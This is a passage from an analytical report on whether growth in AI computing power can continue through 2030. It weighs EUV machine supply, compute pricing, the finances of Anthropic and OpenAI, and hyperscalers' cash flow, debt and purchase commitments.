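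The illustration also leaves out improvements in the machines. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, and it is working to raise the power of the machines' light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If upgrades raised the output of the average machine by 5 percent a year, growth in computing power would be about 44 to 62 percent.

Other omissions could lower the result. Part of the improvement in chips comes from finer circuits, which can require more EUV passes per wafer. If so, a gigawatt would need more than 3.5 machines, and multiplying the two growth rates would count some of the gain twice. The calculation also assumes that factories, memory and packaging keep up with the machines.

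### One developer's share

In 2026, Nesov projected how much compute a leading developer might control, excluding the compute that cloud companies use to sell its models.

| End of year | Gigawatts | Growth over the year | Gigawatts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | – | – |
| 2028 | 17 | 70% | 7 |
| 2029 | 28 | 65% | 11 |
| 2030 | 40 | 43% | 12 |

The projected growth of 43 percent in the final year falls within the range of 30 to 50 percent, but this is growth in gigawatts. If chips improve by 20 to 35 percent a year, the developer's computing power would still grow by roughly 70 to 90 percent. The projection does not independently support Patel's view, because Nesov based the figures for 2028 and later on an estimate of global compute by SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm.

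Growth in the yearly additions slows earlier than growth in the total. The additions rise by more than half between 2028 and 2029, from 7 to 11 gigawatts, but by only 9 percent in 2030, when the total still grows by 43 percent.

### The delay between production and the installed stock

The same delay applies to the whole industry. Suppose that yearly output, measured in computing power, has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then slows abruptly to 1.4-fold. If output in the last year of fast growth was 1 unit, it was 0.4 units the year before and 0.16 the year before that. Adding up output from all the years through the last year of fast growth gives an installed stock of 1.67 units.

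| Years after the slowdown | Output that year | Installed stock | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.5× |
| 1 | 1.40 | 3.07 | 1.84× |
| 2 | 1.96 | 5.03 | 1.64× |
| 3 | 2.74 | 7.77 | 1.55× |
| 4 | 3.84 | 11.61 | 1.49× |

In the first three years the stock grows 4.7-fold, while yearly output grows only 2.7-fold. If production slowed in 2030, the compute in use would therefore keep growing by more than 50 percent a year until 2033. The example assumes that nobody retires old chips, which is realistic during a shortage. Patel has seen AI developers sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, well above his estimate of what the chips cost to run.

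### Could older factories or new suppliers prevent the slowdown?

TSMC and other companies have many factories that make 7-nanometre and older chips, and some of these factories have no EUV machines. Patel's interviewer suggested that they could also make AI chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does about a third as many operations per second as a recent Blackwell processor. Some of that difference comes from Blackwell's better design, which Nvidia could also use on the older process.

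Patel replies that comparing raw operations understates the gap, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves much faster within a chip than between chips, so a system of many weaker chips loses time moving data between them. Blackwell performs about 20 times better than Hopper when running the models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second, although it is only two to three times better in raw operations.

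This comparison is weaker evidence against using old factories than it looks. Hopper and Blackwell belong to the same manufacturing generation, so most of the 20-fold gain must have come from design and networking. Patel says that engineers could transfer only some of these improvements to 7-nanometre chips, but he accepts that companies may use the old factories anyway if compute becomes valuable enough. The old factories would probably add some supply, though it would cost more and use more electricity. This would raise the total only once, and growth would slow again when the old factories were full.

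New chipmakers would also have to buy their EUV machines from ASML, so they would not remove the limit on those machines. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started Terafab, a project to build a very large chip factory. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but would need much longer to develop a competitive manufacturing process. Cooperation with TSMC could solve that problem. TSMC confirmed in October that the two sides were discussing it, on condition that TSMC operates the factory.

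China could eventually become an independent source of supply. Patel expects it to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not to be mass-producing them by then. He notes that ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. New types of memory could also reduce the need for EUV. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce far more memory from each EUV pass, but their factories would first need extensive new equipment.

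### Can ASML expand faster?

Patel argued in March that ASML could make only slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML's plans since then suggest it could reach that rate in 2028, two years early. According to RTÉ, ASML said in April that it could ship 60 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, 25 percent more than in 2025, and 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65 and said it planned 30 percent more for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

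Customers have started to make down payments, and Morningstar's analyst found nearly all of the additional capacity for 2027 already booked. ASML does not need new clean rooms for the planned expansion, according to StatementDog. One reason is that it is cutting the time to build and test a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, as The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports. ASML could then build about 40 percent more machines in the same floor space, which would cover the increase planned for 2027, but a second increase of 30 percent would need further improvements.

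In October, ASML announced that even this supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company is studying an increase of more than 30 percent for 2028 and that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

The later growth rate depends on whether ASML keeps increasing its output after 2028. The next table compares two possibilities, again starting from 275 installed machines. Both follow ASML's plan until 2028 and assume that chips improve by 20 to 35 percent a year.

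| ASML's output after 2028 | Installed machines, end of 2030 | Most AI chips they could support | Growth in machines in 2031 | Growth in computing power delivered once AI's share stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 110 a year | about 755 | about 215 gigawatts a year | 15% | 37–55% |
| Keeps growing 30% a year | about 860 | about 245 gigawatts a year | 28% | 54–73% |

Reaching 110 machines early therefore barely changes the long-run growth rate if output then stays flat. The slowdown to 30 to 50 percent depends on ASML's output levelling off. To avoid the slowdown, ASML would have to make about 185 machines in 2030, nearly three times as many as in 2026, and its suppliers would have to expand at the same pace. They are cautious because they would have to invest years before the chips earned any revenue.

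TSMC is adding capacity, but its customers keep raising their orders, and the expansion so far has not closed the gap between supply and demand. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

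## Company accounts and what revenue can buy

Suppliers determine how many chips exist, but each developer's share of them depends on what it can pay. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so for them a gigawatt is a yearly expense. The amount a developer can afford is:

affordable gigawatts = (revenue + outside funding) × share spent on compute ÷ yearly price per gigawatt

Outside funding means the money from investors and lenders that the developer spends in that year. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion and no outside funding, spends 60 percent of its revenue on compute and pays $12 billion a year per gigawatt:

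$100 billion × 0.6 ÷ $12 billion = 5 gigawatts

To increase its compute by 40 percent, the developer needs 7 gigawatts. At the same price, that capacity costs $84 billion a year, so revenue has to rise to $140 billion if the share spent on compute doesn't change. If the price also rises by 20 percent, to $14.4 billion per gigawatt per year, the cost rises to $100.8 billion and the developer needs $168 billion of revenue, an increase of 68 percent.

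The price increase has less effect if long contracts protect the developer's existing compute from it. Better chips also help if the developer wants 40 percent more computing power rather than a set number of gigawatts. If each new gigawatt provides 30 percent more computation than an existing one, about 1.5 new gigawatts are enough.

| How the developer grows by 40 percent | Yearly cost of compute | Revenue needed | Growth in revenue |
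|---|---|---|---|
| 2 more gigawatts, same price | $84 billion | $140 billion | 40% |
| 2 more gigawatts, all compute 20% dearer | $101 billion | $168 billion | 68% |
| 2 more gigawatts, only the new ones 20% dearer | $89 billion | $148 billion | 48% |
| 40% more computing power from better chips, same price per gigawatt | $78 billion | $131 billion | 31% |

### What a gigawatt costs

The $12 billion is a round number, but several estimates come close to it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. To cover running costs and recover the $38 billion within five years, without interest or profit, an owner must charge $8.5 billion a year. With a return of 10 percent a year, the charge rises to $10.9 billion. Dylan Patel's figure of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt would raise it to about $14 billion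 at the same return.

Rental contracts give another estimate. Developers have paid up to $2.40 an hour to rent an H100, which Patel estimates costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, a gigawatt can power about 700,000 of them. They cost their owner $8.6 billion a year and bring in $14.7 billion at the highest contract price.

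OpenAI's accounts for 2025 point to a similar price. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year and paid close to half of this to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during the year. If the average was 1.25 gigawatts, the payments to Microsoft come to about $13 billion per gigawatt. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI also used other suppliers and some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute.

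The H100 prices also show how scarce compute was in 2026, since the rent for an older chip would normally fall as better ones arrive. At $2.40 an hour, the owner earns 71 percent more than the chip costs. Developers that need compute at short notice pay extra. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and acknowledged that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

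### How price joins the two limits

Suppose developers as a group double the money they spend on compute while supply grows by 40 percent. At the old price, they would want twice as much compute as before but could get only 1.4 times as much. They would bid against each other, and the price could rise by up to 43 percent before they ran out of money:

2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43

Until the price has risen that far, they remain supply-limited, and much of their new revenue goes to the owners of the chips. If the group starts with 5 gigawatts at $12 billion each, its spending rises from $60 billion to $120 billion. Only $24 billion of the increase buys the 2 additional gigawatts at the old price, and the other $36 billion covers the price increase on all 7 gigawatts.

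If the developers' money grows more slowly than the supply of compute, they become revenue-limited. For example, if their money grows by 20 percent and the supply grows by 40 percent, they can buy all the compute only if its price falls by 14 percent. Otherwise, some goes to other users or remains unsold.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, describes how the growth of AI revenue might slow as the industry matures, from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 percent, and finally to the 20 to 30 percent typical of large technology companies. The table assumes that spending on compute follows the same path and that supply grows by 40 percent a year.

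| Yearly growth in spending on compute | Price change that matches spending to supply | What limits developers at the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | +114% | Supply |
| 2× | +43% | Supply |
| 1.5× | +7% | Supply, but only just |
| 1.2–1.3× | −14% to −7% | Revenue |

Slow revenue growth might not slow the growth of compute immediately. An owner who rents out an H100 for $2.40 an hour could cut the price by 42 percent before it fell below the cost of $1.40. If rents fell by 14 percent a year, they would take about three and a half years to reach that level. Until then, developers with 20 percent more money each year could buy 40 percent more compute each year. Even below $1.40, owners would keep renting out their existing chips, since most of that cost is the purchase price, which they have already paid. But they would have little reason to order new chips, so supply would grow more slowly.

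Revenue is still growing much faster than the rate in any of these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $18 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $27 billion in the third, an increase of 48 percent. If that pace continued for a year, their revenue would grow almost fivefold. Quarterly growth would have to fall below 9 percent for their revenue to grow more slowly than a supply that expands by 40 percent a year.

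### Demand for tokens and capacity to process them

Epoch AI expected a token shortage in May 2026 because demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to meet it was growing 3.4-fold.

To estimate capacity, its researchers modelled how quickly Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The researchers then corrected the model with 111 test runs on real hardware, which lowered its estimate for one type of system by more than a third. The result depends heavily on how much text the model has to read for each request:

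| Text the model reads per request | Capacity at the end of 2025 (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens, as in long agent tasks | 500 million |

Demand grew roughly tenfold in a year, according to both the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI looked at how much engineers at Apple and employees at Meta use AI. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these workers, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

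These ranges are too wide to show when a shortage would begin. At the low end of demand and with short requests, the chips had a hundred times the capacity needed. If the ratio of demand to capacity grew 2.9-fold each year, demand would use up this surplus in a little over four years. At the high end and with the longest requests, demand was already eight times capacity.

The tenfold growth also doesn't directly measure unmet demand, because Google and other providers can only process as many tokens as their chips can handle. If they processed ten times as many tokens on chips with 3.4 times the capacity, they must have used smaller models or more efficient software, or moved chips from other work. Li's later finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year suggests that the gap is somewhat smaller than Epoch AI first estimated.

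Revenue also grows more slowly than token use. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew a little more than fourfold in 2025, while token use grew about tenfold. The two figures cover different companies, but they suggest that the average token earned less than half as much as a year earlier. Axios described the same pattern in April 2026, reporting that the cost of compute was falling but use was rising so fast that total spending still increased.

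Competition can lower the price of tokens even as chips get more expensive. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Developers therefore may not be able to pass higher costs on to their customers, even during a chip shortage.

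### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. An amendment a week later added unaudited results for the third quarter. OpenAI's figures come from press reports about what it told investors, such as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

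| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | about +$2.2 billion | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. Anthropic's adjusted margin excludes pay in shares and charges for a donation programme. With these costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The higher price of short-term compute could account for all of this loss. If short-term compute cost only 13 percent more than compute under long contracts, the premium would make up about $575 million of the $5.0 billion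 spent on it.

Anthropic's revenue looks larger than OpenAI's partly because of accounting. When customers buy Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share when its models are sold this way. Anthropic can't spend the cloud company's share on compute, so the formula overstates how much compute Anthropic can afford unless that share is subtracted.

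Annualised revenue, which extrapolates a recent period to a full year, is a less reliable measure. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion.

You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. That is more than the $8.9 billion it spent in the first half of the year. In 2023 it spent $433 million. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

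These figures support the 60 percent in the example. Anthropic spent about 59 percent of its third-quarter revenue on compute. If OpenAI spreads its $50 billion of compute spending evenly over the year, compute made up $12.5 billion, or 60 percent, of its roughly $21 billion in costs that quarter. However, OpenAI covered those costs with outside funding as well as revenue, and its compute alone cost more than its revenue.

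At $12 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's spending would buy 3.3 gigawatts and OpenAI's 4.2. Anthropic probably gets less, because it pays more for its short-term compute. Both would still have at least doubled their capacity since the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic an estimated 1.4.

### Customers and researchers compete for the same chips

The best published breakdowns of spending cover 2025. Epoch AI compiled them for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The table converts them into dollars per $100 of revenue. The last row is an estimate for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 that assumes inference took a third of its compute spending. That share is probably slightly too high, since inference took less in the first half of the year.

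| Per $100 of revenue | Inference compute | Research compute | Staff and other costs | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $60 | $91 | $64 | −$116 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $72 | $268 | $253 | −$492 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $33 | $678 | $444 | −$1,056 |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | about $20 | about $39 | about $26 | +$15 |

All three companies spent more on research compute than on inference in 2025, and outside funding paid for much of it. Anthropic's finances have improved greatly since then, mainly because its revenue grew much faster than its costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 40 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than 18 percent of its revenue on inference compute. If that had been its only direct cost, its gross margin would have exceeded 80 percent.

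The real improvement was probably smaller. The 2025 estimate comes from The Information's reports on Anthropic's projections. Epoch AI also treated all direct costs as inference compute, although some may have been payments to cloud companies.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). To earn more from these customers, Anthropic has to process more tokens or charge more for each. When it cannot get more chips, it can process more tokens by making its software more efficient or taking chips from research.

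Moving chips from research to serving customers can be very profitable in the short run. In the example, a developer spends 60 percent of its revenue on compute at $12 billion per gigawatt. If moving a gigawatt to customers brings in $20 billion, the developer can buy another gigawatt with that revenue the following year. Anthropic's estimated spending on inference would buy about 1.1 gigawatts, so each gigawatt serving customers brings in an average of about $60 billion a year. An additional gigawatt would earn less, because the developer might have to lower its prices to find enough customers. The average may also be too high, since cloud companies may use their own chips to run some of the models they resell.

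A developer that shifts too much computing power from research to serving customers risks losing those customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that were weaker in practice than its competitors'. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter but by only 47 percent in the third. OpenAI's growth recovered in the third quarter, helped by new models, price changes and demand from businesses. Two companies over one quarter are weak evidence, but they suggest that revenue depends on recent research, so a developer cannot safely cut research whenever chips are short.

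More efficient inference reduces the conflict. In speculative decoding, a common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. In Epoch AI's model of inference, this lets the same chips produce 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Most large providers probably use it already, so further gains have to come from other methods. If another method doubled the output of each chip, a developer that spends 20 percent of its revenue on inference could serve the same customers for 10 percent and spend the other 10 percent on research.

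### When outside funding stops growing

A company can pay for compute with money it has raised, but only for a limited time. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. At $12 billion per gigawatt-year, this would pay for four additional gigawatts for three years. After that, Anthropic would need new funding or enough revenue to keep paying for them.

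When a company depends partly on outside funding and that funding stops growing, its spending grows more slowly than its revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent at a yearly rate of about $84 billion, of which roughly $40 billion came from revenue and $44 billion from outside funding or savings. If its revenue grew by 40 percent and the other $44 billion stayed flat, its total spending would rise by only 19 percent. To spend 40 percent more, it would need 84 percent more revenue. Anthropic, which covers its adjusted costs from revenue, would need only 40 percent more. If both companies' revenue and the supply of chips grew by 40 percent, OpenAI would be revenue-limited, while Anthropic could still buy its full share of the new chips.

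Anthropic also has less financial freedom than its margin suggests, because it has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup these commitments, and warns that it could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to saturation.

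For a developer without outside funding, the largest share of revenue that research compute can take is:

research share = 100% − inference − staff and other costs − profit

Based on its estimated third-quarter costs, Anthropic could spend 39 percent of its revenue on research compute if it kept its adjusted margin of 15 percent, and 54 percent if it made no profit. In 2025, its inference, staff and other costs exceeded its revenue, so without outside funding it could not have paid for any research compute unless it had cut those costs.

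Raising the share from 39 to 54 percent would increase research compute once, by 38 percent, or about one year's growth at the rates in question. After that, if the price of compute stayed constant, research compute could grow no faster than revenue unless inference or other costs took a smaller share.

A higher price would reduce research compute more than total compute if the developer keeps serving its customers. Suppose the developer with $100 billion of revenue spends $20 billion on inference and $40 billion on research compute, which buys 1.7 and 3.3 gigawatts respectively. If the price of all its compute rises by 20 percent, the same inference costs $24 billion, and the remaining $36 billion buys 2.5 gigawatts for research. Total compute falls by 17 percent, but research compute falls by 25 percent.

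## Financing and which funding limits would bind first

A developer that rents its compute needs someone else to pay for the data centre first. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this is often a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle that owns very large data centres. The hyperscaler spends about $38 billion per gigawatt, equal to several years' rent, before it collects any rent. The money comes from its own business, lenders or shareholders. If any of these sources ran short, compute could grow more slowly even while developers' revenue was still rising.

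### Hyperscalers' operating cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI used quarterly filings from 2023 onwards to compare the operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the cash their businesses generate before any investment) with their capital expenditure (what they spend on buildings and equipment). Capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow 23 percent. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would begin to exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

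This happened on time or slightly early. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossover to the second quarter. *五家科技巨头财报出炉*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026), gives third-quarter figures that add up to about −$26 billion for four of the companies. Oracle, which the total leaves out, had already gone negative.

| Company | When Epoch AI's trend reached zero free cash flow | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
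|---|---|---|
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Meta went negative a year ahead of the trend, and Alphabet went negative three quarters ahead. Alphabet's first negative quarter was the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

A single quarter's free cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and bought inventory for its new TPU sales business, while Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Microsoft spent less than planned because suppliers delivered some capacity late. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September. Three months earlier, the twelve-month figure was $151 billion, so another fall of that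 size would make it negative.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a data centre at once but deducts the cost from its profits over many years. All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI made its comparison. If they stopped raising outside money, their capital expenditure could grow only about as fast as their operating cash flow. With 23 percent more money each year, and hardware that each year gives 1.39 times as much computing power per dollar, they could buy about 1.7 times as much computing power each year as the year before. That is well below the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales but above the slow case of 30 to 50 percent.

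The four companies' plans for 2027 require more than their operating cash flow. Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Yicai reports that the industry expects $1.3 trillion. If operating cash flow roughly matches spending in 2026 and then grows by 23 percent, it will reach about $900 billion in 2027. The companies would then need about $100 billion of outside money to spend $1 trillion, or $400 billion to spend $1.3 trillion, before any dividends or share buybacks.

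S&P Global Ratings expects its group of six companies, which includes Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Outside funding therefore has to last several years, and the forecast of a recovery assumes that customers keep paying for the new capacity.

### Borrowing

Companies have borrowed heavily to close the gap. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The Bank of England expects hyperscalers alone to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

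So far, lenders have charged more but have kept lending. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, told members of the European Parliament in November that large bond sales had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros, but that euro-area investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly (Lagarde, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI investment may be helping to raise real interest rates worldwide.

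Higher interest rates alone would hardly slow construction, because chips wear out or become outdated so quickly that interest is a small part of their yearly cost. The bonds for Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana, yielded 6.58 percent. At that rate, an owner must charge about $10.1 billion a year for a gigawatt to cover its costs within five years. If the rate rose by two percentage points, the charge would rise by 5 percent, to $10.6 billion.

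The amount lenders will provide is a tighter limit. Advanced computing made up less than 6 percent of bond sales by financially strong companies outside the financial sector in 2023, and about 31 percent in 2026. The share cannot rise fivefold again, since that would take it above 100 percent. Even a doubling would leave lenders dependent on one industry for most of their new corporate bonds.

The largest American banks already have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Borrowing can therefore pay for a few more years of fast growth, but after that, borrowing itself has to grow at closer to the pace of the whole bond market.

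### Investors' willingness to cover losses

Shareholders can change their minds faster than lenders. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent after its third-quarter results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, although weak advertising revenue also contributed. Meta's fell 7 percent after its results, which Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, interprets as a sign that investors worry about the cost of data centres. Investors responded better to Microsoft, which had positive free cash flow and faster cloud growth than analysts expected.

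None of these companies is close to running out of money. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares earlier in 2026. But managers may cut their budgets to protect the share price long before they have to, which would slow the growth of compute.

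OpenAI covers about half of its spending with outside funding or savings. If investors stopped contributing and its savings ran out, it would have to halve its spending or double its revenue. Anthropic covers its adjusted costs from revenue, so without new investment it could keep the compute it has but would find it harder to add more.

The sources of money also depend on one another. Chipmakers often finance the companies that buy their chips, and Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB warns such deals inflate the revenue both sides expect. Alphabet and Amazon also record gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value. A fall in Anthropic's value would therefore both make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reduce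 the reported profits of two of its compute suppliers.

### Purchase commitments

Hyperscalers have also promised to pay for chips, energy and buildings they have not yet received. Financial authorities and journalists have added up these promises in different ways.

| Who counted | Which companies | What the count includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Future leases and other orders | over $3 trillion |
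| Federal Reserve | Seven large technology companies | Leases that have not started, contracts that require payment even for unused capacity, guarantees | over $3 trillion |
| ECB | Bloomberg's five plus Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic | Commitments that do not appear as debt | over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | Leases, orders, guarantees and backup loans, plus existing debt | slightly over $4 trillion |

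The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) breaks Bloomberg's total down into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. That total also includes some spending unrelated to data centres. The Bank of England's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

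The Federal Reserve counted commitments nearly four times as large as the $800 billion of debt on the same number of companies' balance sheets. The commitments have also grown faster than that debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of future leases and other obligations, more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

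In the short run, these commitments keep compute growing. If investors lost confidence in 2027, companies would still have to take delivery of much of what they had ordered, and new data centres would keep opening for a year or two. Later, the same contracts would use up money that could have paid for newer chips. Under American accounting rules, a lease counts as a liability only once the asset is in use. The ECB expects this hidden debt to move gradually onto companies' balance sheets and weaken their credit ratings if earnings disappoint. Meta, for example, is due to start paying for its leased sites in Texas in 2028 and Louisiana in 2029.

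Companies' commitments vary greatly relative to their revenue. Meta's commitments of over $800 billion are about three times its annualised third-quarter revenue, while Anthropic's $895 billion is 13 times its own.

### Ordering for revenue that does not arrive

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why a developer might buy less compute than its forecasts justify. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and it had to order data centres one or two years before it needed them. Amodei said that if the company ordered enough compute for another tenfold increase and the revenue came a year late, it could go bankrupt.

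The risk depends strongly on how much growth the developer expects. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of revenue and $25 billion of non-compute costs, and it orders compute worth 60 percent of the revenue it expects next year. If the growth arrives a year late, revenue stays at $100 billion, but the developer must still pay for the compute.

| Expected growth in revenue | Compute ordered for the year | Shortfall if the growth comes a year late |
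|---|---|---|
| 10× | $600 billion | $525 billion |
| 3× | $180 billion | $105 billion |
| 2× | $120 billion | $45 billion |
| 1.4× | $84 billion | $9 billion |

No lender is likely to cover a shortfall of five times a company's revenue, but a shortfall of 9 percent is normal in a bad year. Developers therefore benefit most from ordering compute cautiously while revenue is growing fast, and they could safely order closer to their forecasts once growth slows. In the threefold case, a developer that ordered half as much compute would lose $15 billion instead of $105 billion.

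Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis replied in March that this caution had left Anthropic with less access to compute than OpenAI, which had signed much larger contracts. Events since then support him. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from less than $9 billion in November 2025 to $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a compute order that assumed very fast growth would have been close to the right size. Instead, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to expensive short-term contracts.

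The extra cost was small compared with the loss Amodei feared. If short-term compute cost 30 percent more than compute under long contracts, Anthropic paid about $1.2 billion extra in the quarter, or 7 percent of its revenue. That estimate excludes the sales and research Anthropic lost because it could not get enough compute at any price. Its large commitments since then suggest that it now considers a shortage the greater danger, though they also expose it to the risk Amodei described.

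### Why longer projects could make investors more cautious

The delay between ordering compute and earning money from it is longer for larger projects. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long each type of expansion takes.

| What a larger project requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
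| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho argue that investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion at a time, because they do not know whether a thousandfold expansion would be profitable. After each expansion, they will wait until the new models earn money before deciding about the next. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time, so investors have to wait longer each time to judge the results.

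Their example is OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion worth by about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, so the dollar value would grow roughly 1.5-fold a year on average. Because hardware also improves, computing power would still roughly double each year.

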